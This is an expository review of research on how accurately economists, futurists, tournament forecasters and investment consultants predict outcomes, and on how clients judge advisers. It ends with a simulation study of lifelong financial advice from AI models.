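The sceptics' best economic evidence is about recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), An, Jalles and Loungani examined forecasts of national output for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally recognised that recession years would differ from other years, but they greatly underestimated how bad each recession would be until the year was nearly over. Private and official forecasters made almost identical mistakes, so consulting both would have given a government little more warning than consulting one.

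The US Congressional Budget Office publishes reviews of how accurate its two-year and five-year economic forecasts have been. It has generally found them about as accurate as those of the White House and the average of private forecasters, and all of them have struggled to predict turning points in the economy. Because the three have different political and commercial interests, their similar accuracy is some evidence against bias, but it is weaker evidence of skill, since they could be equally accurate even if none of them beat a simple rule.

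For growth over a decade or more, it is hard to beat the simple forecast that a country's growth will move towards the world average. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argue that forecasters put too much weight on a country's recent growth. Unusually fast growth rarely lasts and tends to fall back towards that average. In earlier work with Easterly and Kremer, they found that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3.

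When growth in successive decades has a correlation of 0.2 and varies about equally in both, the best forecast keeps only a fifth of a country's lead over the average. Suppose the average country grows by 2% a year and one country has been growing by 7%. The forecast for its next decade is 3% a year. At 7%, its economy would almost double in ten years, but at 3% it would grow by about a third. An adviser who recommends investing there because of the boom has made a large error, even if all her figures for the past decade are correct, and her client has no obvious reason to rate her advice lower for this error.

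World population is much easier to forecast. In 1958 the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. The error was around 3% after 42 years. The population more than doubled in that time, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by more than 50%.

Population is predictable over decades because it changes slowly. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive now, and demographers know roughly how many will die at each age. World population is easier to forecast than a single country's because migration cancels out and an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another.

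Even so, an accurate total can make a forecast look better than it is. One of the forecasts that Muehlhauser collected, from 1980, predicted that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That overstated the total by about 3%, but it overstated the increase, which is what matters to someone deciding how many new schools to build, by about 10%.

A single piece of long-term advice can depend on some quantities that are much harder to predict than others. A pension plan, for instance, depends on how long people of the client's age will live, which changes slowly, and on what her investments will earn, which is far harder to predict. A reviewer might be able to judge the plan's assumptions about lifespan well but hardly be able to judge those about investment returns, and a single rating of the whole plan would not show this difference.

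### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Researchers could grade old forecasts instead of waiting decades to grade new ones. Muehlhauser tried this with forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found for the true figure differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

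Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. In most cases there was no baseline to compare them with either.

Muehlhauser doubted that the forecasters always had much reason to be accurate, since as far as he could tell nobody had checked the results of even the best-known exercises. He found few studies that could show which methods improve forecasts. He was also unsure how far any of this applied to his employer, Open Philanthropy, whose staff write forecasts quickly, and often imprecisely, when they recommend grants.

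He then commissioned a new study that aimed to cover at least 400 long-range forecasts, but the graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecaster predicted in 1975 that deep-space communication stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Another forecaster predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the graders marked this forecast wrong too, because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.

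Muehlhauser knew of no study that avoided these problems and graded a large, varied set of forecasts of ten years or more. He thought Tetlock's work came closest. A 2023 update to Muehlhauser's review refers readers to the 25-year study.

Advice is usually even harder to grade. "You should be comfortable in retirement" gives no date or probability and doesn't define "comfortable". A firm that wanted to test how well its advisers predict outcomes would have to make them record a checkable prediction when they give the advice, such as the chance that a client's income at seventy will exceed £25,000 in today's money.

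### The dispute over futurists

Two writers who graded old predictions in 2022 reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) responds to people who dismiss all thinking about the distant future on the grounds that past attempts went badly. Karnofsky asked a research firm, Arb, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted only predictions about events at least thirty years away.

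Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Karnofsky thought many of them were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar success rate, but with less impressive predictions. Heinlein got about 35% right, helped by safe claims, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky judged the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and admitted that others could judge the same predictions differently.

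Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all those he could assess had poor records. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. He could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or not yet due. Luu blames a shallow grasp of the subjects, reliance on one or two big ideas and a failure to learn from past mistakes.

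For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as having been right, a choice he concedes is biased. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions, most of them for the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu notes that a method like Caplan's will almost never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. It would therefore be of little use to a client who wanted to know what her industry would look like in twenty years.

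Differences in grading explain much of the disagreement. An admirer of Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 predictions on a Wikipedia list (86%) as right or nearly right, while Luu's figure for the same list is 7%. Karnofsky, relying on other people's assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, places him between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu's scores also depend on how strict he is, since he would give Yegge seven or eight out of nine for getting the general direction right. Because two graders can differ by a factor of twelve on the same person's predictions, we can learn very little about how accuracy changes with time by comparing different people's success rates.

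Neither writer had a numerical baseline, though Karnofsky used Arb's ratings of each prediction's difficulty. Karnofsky's claim is also easier to defend, because he only needs to show that long-range predictions are sometimes good enough to take seriously. Luu wants to know which methods to trust, and his evidence is more useful for that question, though he chose his successful examples by hand.

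*Futurism's Track Record* concludes, from one reader's impressions of many old technology predictions, that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, but too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the social consequences. That is discouraging for advice, because a person choosing a career or a government planning a pension system mostly needs to know about timing and consequences.

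### The longest forecasts

Researchers still disagree about how far ahead people can forecast. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects work by supporters and critics of the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. One of its four main questions is to what extent people can predict and control that future. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt address this question in their chapter, "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?". According to a reader's summary in *Bridging Data and Humanity*, they argue that forecasts decades or centuries ahead face serious obstacles, including incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes.

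Better data could reduce the first obstacle but not the second. Knowing who forecast well over shorter horizons may not help much either. In 1997, Tetlock's specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while his non-specialists put it at 13%, and the specialists scored better. Their estimates for the next hundred years, which nobody can score until 2097, were 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists would give almost the same forecast as trusting the non-specialists.

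## Whether good forecasters can be recognised in advance

A client who can't judge a thirty-year plan may still be able to pick a good adviser. She could look at how the adviser's earlier forecasts turned out, or at signs that don't depend on results, such as how the adviser reasons. Researchers have tested both methods in forecasting tournaments, where they work fairly well for forecasts a few months ahead. Outside tournaments, people often judge an adviser by other signs, such as how confident the adviser sounds or how much advice the adviser gives.

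### Accuracy that lasts from year to year

The best evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about events less than a year away, such as whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and their accuracy in the next. If accuracy is normally distributed, the more accurate of two forecasters in one year will also be more accurate the next year about 73% of the time.

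When the researchers sorted the questions by region, type of answer and how long they stayed open, people who did well on one group also tended to do well on the others.

Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. About 70% kept that status the next year. Kokotajlo takes this as proof that their success was not mostly luck, but the figure probably overstates the skill they brought with them. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of the top 2% would reach the top 2% again. Working with other superforecasters may explain much of the difference, since teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

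Besides past record, people's traits, working conditions and habits predicted their accuracy. A model that combined them had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. The best forecasters did better on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent longer thinking about their forecasts and updating them. The correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new people, because 0.64 measures how well the model fits the people it was built on. Some of the habits, such as frequent updating, can also be seen only once someone has started forecasting.

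Claims about which trait matters most are harder to check. Tetlock has written that a commitment to revising beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo could not find data behind this claim or an account of how Tetlock measured the trait.

### How long a record has to be

Even if skill persists, a few good predictions are not enough to identify a good forecaster. The volunteers answered about 60 questions a year on average in the first two years of the tournament. Suppose that skill is stable and that every question is equally informative. If a person's scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, then two separate records of n questions each have a correlation of

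nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For this to equal 0.65 when n is 60, r must be about 0.03. Two records of ten questions each would then have a correlation of only 0.24.

The winner of a tournament can be an especially poor guide. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model to show that 100 questions may be too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. For example, suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50%, while a rival says 40% or 60% at random. On each question, the rival's Brier score is 0.09 better than the perfect forecaster's if the rival leans the right way and 0.11 worse otherwise. To win over 100 questions, the rival must lean the right way at least 56 times, and the chance of that is 14%. Over ten questions, the rival needs only six, and the chance is 38%. If the perfect forecaster faces twenty such rivals over 100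 questions, there is a 95% chance that at least one will win against her.

This is consistent with the results of the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters probably differed much more in skill than these two do, and it is easier to find a group in which most forecasters are good than to find the single best one.

A retirement adviser's record is likely to be much less informative than a tournament forecaster's. Even if a hundred of her clients have retired, many of them lived through the same booms and crashes, so their results are not a hundred independent tests. A firm could also ask its advisers for short-term forecasts, and would soon have enough results to compare the advisers. But it would have to assume that those who are better at predicting next year's inflation are also better at planning for the next thirty years.

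### What written reasons reveal

Another way to judge forecasters is to read their reasons. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to look for two habits: the use of comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past cases, and *dialectical complexity*, meaning the weighing of conflicting considerations. A question from 2019 illustrates the first habit. Forecasters had to say whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is a first step towards estimating how often they happen.

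The researchers examined 27,507 forecasts by 485 people recruited for the 2019 tournament through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They averaged the software's scores for each person and compared each average with that person's accuracy.

| Feature of the written reasons | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
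|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.32 is enough to pick the better of two forecasters about 60% of the time, and a correlation of 0.18 about 56%. These are modest improvements on guessing, but a forecaster's reasons can be read before any results are known.

Earlier evidence for comparison classes relied on forecasters' own reports of using them. Kokotajlo had questioned this evidence because people might use comparison classes mostly on questions where good ones exist, and those questions might be easier. Karvetski and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring each forecast against others on the same question. They also found that people were poor judges of their own reasoning. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, the software's measure of comparison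 classes correlated with accuracy at 0.33, while forecasters' own reports correlated at only 0.15.

The software's scores partly reflected how much people wrote. Those who wrote more tended to score higher on both habits and, in the 2019 data, were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12). But both habits predicted accuracy better than length did.

The results also suggest that rewarding people for good reasons instead of good forecasts leads them to write more without making them more accurate. In the project's fourth year, the researchers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their reasons followed the training guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. Among trained people who worked alone, those judged on their reasons wrote an average of 62 words per forecast, compared with 46 for the others, but were no more accurate. In teams, they wrote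 73 words, compared with 54, and were slightly less accurate.

Across all four years, this kind of reward raised the software's measure of comparison classes about as much as training did, but its estimated gain in accuracy was less than half as large (0.04 standard deviations against 0.09). The rewarded forecasters had learned to write more like good forecasters without becoming much better at forecasting. A firm that promoted advisers for well-argued plans could similarly expect the arguments to improve more than the advice.

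Even without such a reward, the findings may not apply to advice. Karvetski and colleagues point out that tournaments reward only accuracy, while political commentators often work where persuasion matters more. An adviser trying to sell a plan may mention only the past cases that make it look good.

### Agreement with other forecasters

A judge can also look at how close a forecaster's estimates are to other people's. Suppose forecaster i's estimate is the truth plus an error of her own with variance σᵢ², and that she is compared with the average of n others whose independent errors each have variance σ². The expected squared distance between her estimate and their average is

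σᵢ² + σ²/n.

The second term is almost the same for everyone, so the people closest to the average tend to have the smallest errors. If the others are known to be skilled, σ² is smaller and the method needs fewer of them. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest this would work over short horizons, because its combined forecasts gave more weight to people with good records, and very few individuals beat them.

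But the method can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters are too optimistic by b, then b cancels out when they are compared with each other. A forecaster who avoids the mistake has an expected squared distance of b² + σᵢ² + σ²/n, so she looks worse than equally careful colleagues who make it. This is a serious weakness for long-term advice, because advisers often use the same textbooks and assumptions about investment returns, and decades may pass before anyone finds out that those assumptions were wrong.

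### Confidence

People who don't know an adviser's record may judge her by how confident she sounds, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This is reasonable if advisers who sound more confident are right more often, but otherwise it rewards overconfidence.

Suppose two advisers each get 70% of their yes-or-no forecasts right. One always says she is 70% sure, and the other always says she is 95% sure. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.27 (lower is better), so a client who picks the more confident adviser gets the worse forecaster. If that adviser predicts that a plan will succeed, the client may also take more risk than she should, because she thinks the plan has a 5% chance of failing when the real figure is 30%.

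Evidence from tournaments gives little reason to prefer confident advisers. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts with the lowest scores tended to explain everything with one big idea and to think they were already good forecasters, while those with the highest scores were more doubtful about their ability. But cautious language isn't a reliable sign of skill either. Tentative wording was associated with accuracy in the 2019 tournament but not in the Good Judgment Project, where training made people both more accurate and less tentative.

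Results can correct a client's mistake quickly if they arrive. An adviser who is right 95% of the time, as she claims, will get three or more of ten forecasts wrong only about 1% of the time. Three mistakes in ten are therefore good evidence that she is overconfident, even though ten forecasts are too few to tell a good forecaster from a slightly better one.

People adjust how much they follow an adviser when they can see how accurate the advice has been. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, who paired people at random with a good or a poor adviser for a set of general knowledge questions. Nobody told them which kind they had, but they saw the right answers as they went along. The experimenters measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means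 adopting it completely. The average was 0.52 with a good adviser and 0.26 with a poor one.

However, people don't make full use of such information. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that participants considered signs of how reliable their own judgment and the adviser's were, but adjusted their use of the advice less than they should have. Advice still improved their decisions almost every time. Retirement planning clients don't regularly receive the right answers, which participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment needed in order to learn.

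### Mistaking more advice for better advice

Being good at something and being good at advising others on it may be separate skills. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (*Tips From the Top*, 2022) tested this in experiments with 8,693 people. Most used a word game in which players have sixty seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of letters.

In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, more than 1,100 people played the game and then said whose advice they would like. They strongly preferred advice from the best players. In the second, 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated its quality. The researchers then randomly assigned another 2,085 people to two groups. One played a round, read advice from a randomly chosen adviser and played five more rounds, while the other played all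 six without advice.

The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the rest. The best players thought their advice was the best, and so did the people who received it without knowing anything about who wrote it. An experiment with darts gave similar results.

To find out why, the researchers had two assistants score the advice on seven features, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. The best players had written more suggestions, and the number of suggestions was the only feature that consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. It did not correlate with how much the advice helped.

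This evidence about ratings of advice is unusually direct because the researchers could measure the outcome within minutes and compare it with the results of people who got no advice. The players could see only their own scores, which tended to rise with practice anyway, so a player who improved could easily credit a long list of tips. Similarly, a client whose pension grows in a rising market could easily credit the adviser.

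The result is limited because, as Young (2022) notes in *Top performers don’t always provide the best advice*, the advice was about how to do something. A successful investor who can't teach anyone to invest might still be worth listening to about what to buy. The players also had little time to absorb what they read, and a long list of suggestions might have been more useful over months. If so, the immediate ratings would have been more accurate than they seemed. The experiments can't rule this out, but they show that people can consistently prefer one adviser's advice even when it is no more effective for the immediate task.

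### From months to decades

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test so far of whether short-term accuracy can settle disagreements about the distant future. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast events over the next few years and estimated the chance of global disasters by 2100. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

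Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a short-term record could distinguish the participants from the public, but not the skilled groups from each other.

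The similar overall scores hid differences between subjects. On four questions about AI, the experts gave higher probabilities to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

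On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Because the experts had the better record on AI, a government choosing advisers by past accuracy would have picked a different group depending on which of the two subjects it checked.

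The AI questions also show the danger of judging people by how closely they agree with skilled forecasters. In 2022, someone who saw a 50% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 would have disagreed sharply with the superforecasters.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other would have. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

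The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave broadly similar estimates, so their accuracy over the past three years was no help in choosing whose view of the next 75 to adopt. Tetlock's specialists and non-specialists had also given almost the same chance of nuclear war within a hundred years.

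Short-term skill might still carry over to long-term forecasting, even though skilled people are as divided about the distant future as everyone else. This finding cannot settle the question, because nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet. The test was also fairly weak. If all 169 participants had scores, a correlation of 0.2 would have had about a 75% chance of reaching significance. The test could easily have missed a smaller correlation, especially as luck plays a large part in a record of 38 questions and the participants were similar in skill.

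Researchers disagree about how to use short-term forecasting records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, and treats the results as an important guide to whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. It acknowledges that extending these methods to long horizons is an unsolved problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, are more doubtful that ordinary tournaments suit extreme risks, because feedback is slow and there are few good early signs of the outcome.

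More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those who were accurate over eight hold different views about 2100.

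## How well clients and consultants judge financial advice

Pension funds, universities and charities, which the investment industry calls *plan sponsors*, hand much of their money to outside investment managers, often on the advice of a consultant. The people who choose these managers have staff, experience, a strong reason to choose well, and far more information than households have when choosing advisers. Within a few years, researchers can compare the managers these institutions hired with the ones they passed over.

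### How sponsors hire and fire managers

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently earned large *excess returns* (returns above a benchmark such as a share index), but these did not continue. In a 2006 draft of the study, summarised by the investment writer LeCompte, managers of American shares had excess returns of 12.0% before sponsors hired them and 0.7% afterwards.

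Sponsors who replaced a manager would have earned about the same if they had kept the manager they fired, so they gained nothing for the cost of switching.

An earlier study found a worse result. According to Institutional Investor, Stewart and three colleagues analysed 7,000 institutional money managers from 1985 to 2000. The previous year's best performers typically took in almost twice as much new money as the worst, but then trailed them by 3.2 percentage points in the first year and by 1.9 points a year over three years.

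In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023) compared the managers American sponsors hired with others they could have hired, rather than with a benchmark. For each of 5,245 hiring decisions, they listed the other managers who offered the same kind of investment that year. Over the next three years, the hired managers earned 0.93% less in total than those on the lists. Public pension funds accounted for the whole shortfall. Their managers earned 1.17% less, while other sponsors did about as well as if they had picked from the lists at random.

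Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past returns raised a manager's chance of being hired by a sponsor by about 29%. Personal connections between the manager's staff and the sponsor's raised it by 18%, but sponsors who hired connected managers did not earn more as a result.

Luck could explain most of the fall in returns after hiring. Suppose that managers' true ability to beat the market averages zero, with a standard deviation of s percentage points a year, and that luck has a standard deviation of e points a year. If a manager has beaten the market by an average of x points over n years, the best estimate of her ability is

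x · s² / (s² + e²/n).

If s is 1 and e is 5, a manager who has beaten the market by 4 points a year for three years should beat it by only about 0.4 points a year after that. A longer record hardly helps, because a manager who really adds 1 point a year would need about a hundred years of results before her average was two standard errors above zero.

### What consultants' recommendations add

Consultants say they look beyond past returns, and the evidence suggests that they do. *Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which an average of 29 consultants a year named the funds of American shares they recommended and scored fund managers on various qualities. A fund that moved from the bottom to the top of the ranking for past performance gained about half a recommendation. The same move in the ranking for clear decision-making, capable portfolio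 managers and a consistent investment philosophy added about six recommendations, and for good service, such as useful reports, it added about 1.2.

These judgments did not identify better funds. Recommended funds earned 7.13% a year before fees, one percentage point less than funds that no consultant recommended. When the researchers gave larger funds more weight, the two groups did about equally well. Funds that had just gained recommendations did no better over the next year or two than funds that had just lost them, which suggests the problem was not that consultants chose well at first and then kept funds on their lists for too long. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a digest of the published version, also reports no evidence that the recommendations add value.

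The study has two important limits. It combined all the consultants' answers, which could hide a few good consultants. It also covered only American shares, whose prices may be especially hard to predict.

Sponsors still acted on the advice. Gaining recommendations from a third of the consultants added about $0.8 billion to a fund within a year. Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that sponsors may want reassurance, or someone to share the blame if a manager does badly. Sponsors also may not know how good the advice is, because consultants don't publish their past recommendations.

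Consultants publish claims about how much their recommendations have earned. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual reality*, checked these claims against private data from consultants and the UK regulator, and found no evidence that the recommendations added value. A draft, *Investment Consultants' Claims about Their Own Performance* (2018), lists several practices that inflated the claims, including using simulated past returns and restricting which funds were counted. For example, a consultant might recommend ten funds, of which five beat the market by 2% and five trail it by 2%. If the consultant drops the five losers and reports only on funds it still recommends, it can claim to have beaten the market by 2%, though clients who invested equally in all ten only matched it.

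### How money can erase a skilled manager's advantage

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) that findings like these do not prove managers lack skill. The more a manager invests in her best ideas, the more her own purchases push up the price, so her advantage shrinks as her fund grows. If investors recognise her skill, they will keep adding money until the fund is too big to beat the market after fees.

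The table shows an invented example with two managers, who differ only in skill.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead over the market with a very small fund | 4 points | 2 points |
| Lead lost for each £1 billion in the fund | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Yearly fee | 1 point | 1 point |
| Fund size at which clients only match the market | £6 billion | £2 billion |
| Manager's yearly income at that size | £60 million | £20 million |

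When manager A has £2 billion, she can expect to beat the market by 3 points, or by 2 points after her fee. Investors see her good results and add £4 billion. Her expected lead then falls to 1 point, which only covers her fee. Anyone who rated A above B was right about their skill, but both managers' clients can now expect the same return. The ratings would have no correlation with later returns, and A's extra skill would raise only her own income.

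Some of the evidence on consultants fits this explanation. The average recommended fund held $4 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the others. Larger funds did worse, and Jenkinson and colleagues found that the difference in size seemed to account for the whole gap in returns.

But the theory doesn't explain why clients of large funds did worse than clients of small ones. If investors stopped adding money once a fund was no better than the alternatives, both groups should have done equally well. The difference suggests that investors put too much money into large funds. The theory also doesn't explain why public pension funds picked managers who did worse than the alternatives. After allowing for fund size, the researchers still found no evidence that following the recommendations helped investors beat their benchmarks.

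Berk and Green's argument is also a better defence of fund managers than of the advice to hire them. A pension fund pays a consultant to get higher returns for its members, who gain nothing if everyone else has already acted on the same advice. To test whether consultants can recognise skill, researchers would need recommendations that investors didn't act on, such as ratings a consultant recorded but kept private.

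### Advice that does not depend on picking winners

Much financial advice concerns matters other than finding skilled managers, such as paying lower fees, spreading money across many investments, paying off expensive debts or saving more. A competent reviewer can judge a lot of this advice on the day the adviser gives it.

Fees are the clearest case. A client might choose between two funds that hold the same shares, one charging 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%. If she invests £100,000 for thirty years and the shares return 5% a year, she ends up with about £408,000 in the cheaper fund or £281,000 in the other. The percentage gap hardly depends on future returns, which nobody knows. The cheaper fund leaves her with 46% more if shares return 3% a year and 44% more if they return 7%. Low fees also still benefit a client when other people pay them too, so Berk and Green's argument doesn't apply.

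The case for diversification depends on how risky single shares are, which past data show fairly well. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates people's finances, assuming that an individual share returns 14.7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 82 percentage points. A few shares do extremely well and raise the average, but under the distribution used in the paper, the same share loses 6.6% in a median year. A client who puts everything into one company is therefore taking a large risk.

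An adviser can tell a client to keep a few months' spending in cash without predicting when she will lose her job. It is harder to say how much a particular client should save, because that depends on how long she will live and what she would give up by spending less now.

### How clients decide whom to trust

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions Matter*, tested whether ordinary people can recognise good advice of this simpler kind. In the online experiment, described in their 2014 draft, *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, 1,274 people watched videos of two financial advisers, played by actors, who disagreed on four topics: paying off debt, diversifying, fund fees and merging retirement accounts. Only one adviser was right on each topic. Participants chose whose advice to follow, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a prize draw.

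Participants were more likely to follow an adviser who gave good advice first and bad advice later than one who did the reverse. The difficulty of the topics also mattered, because people can check advice on an easy topic against what they already know. An adviser who was right on easy topics first could win trust that carried over to harder ones.

Trusting someone who has been right before is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a client thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If he is right on two topics that she understands, the chance that he is a good adviser rises to 76%. But this assumes that he did not choose the topics. If even a poor adviser can find two that he is sure to get right, his correct answers are no evidence of quality, and the chance stays at 50%.

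Later experiments by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues suggest that clients then keep their first impressions because they read unclear evidence as confirming what they already believe. When unsure, clients also relied on the label "Certified Financial Planner", though the experimenters had assigned it without regard to whose advice was right. Bateman cautions in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that the research shows advisers could manipulate clients in this way, not that they do.

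Real meetings with advisers raise similar concerns. The 2014 draft describes a field study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of clients trusted the adviser they met, but only 5% received advice that independent assessors rated as good. Even if everyone who got good advice trusted their adviser, the correlation between trust and good advice could be no higher than about 0.11. However, advice that falls short of "good" isn't necessarily harmful, and the assessors also judged the advice before anyone knew its outcome.

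For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people posing as clients to meet advisers. According to Agnew and colleagues, a large majority of these visitors said they would use the advisers they had met for their own investments, even though they knew that much of the advice had been biased. Their knowledge of the bias makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary client survey.

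Advisers who sincerely believe in their advice can still give poor advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients', trading often, chasing past returns and buying expensive funds. They kept doing so after leaving the profession, so they probably weren't doing it just to win sales. Clients therefore can't rule out poor advice by asking whether an adviser invests the same way.

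Popularity is also an unreliable guide to good advice. In *Finfluencers* (2023), Kakhbod and colleagues found that people whose investment tips on social media tended to lose money had more followers than those whose tips tended to make money.

Some evidence about advisers is favorable. Agnew and colleagues cite research in which people who had consulted a financial planner had more retirement wealth, and other research in which people who followed unbiased computer advice ended up with more efficient portfolios. The first finding is hard to interpret because wealthier people may be more likely to see a planner.

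### AI advice over a simulated lifetime

Many people now put such questions to AI models instead. Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed a broad sample of American adults, and 48% said they had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months. The researchers wanted to know what would happen to people who followed this advice all their lives. They estimated the answer with a simulation, which works as follows:

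1. About 1,000 people each write a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending and a request for advice on investing.
2. The simulation creates a 22-year-old with a job, an income and no savings. It picks a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with those of the simulated person.
3. An AI model answers in 200 words or fewer, and a second model turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
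4. The simulation draws random changes in the person's job, income and investments, and then repeats the process for the next year. It continues until the person dies, at 89 at the latest.

In one case, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asked how to start investing safely. Following the answer meant spending $22,847, putting $1,000 into safe assets and investing $5,633 in a broad share fund. A year later, the safe assets were worth $1,020 and the share fund $6,247.

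The researchers simulated 1,000 lives with advice from GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, and got similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the results with what their survey respondents were doing and with *life cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives.

By this standard, the advice was good on the basics. More than 99% of the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, while a third of the respondents held none. Almost all the simulated people had substantial savings by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000.

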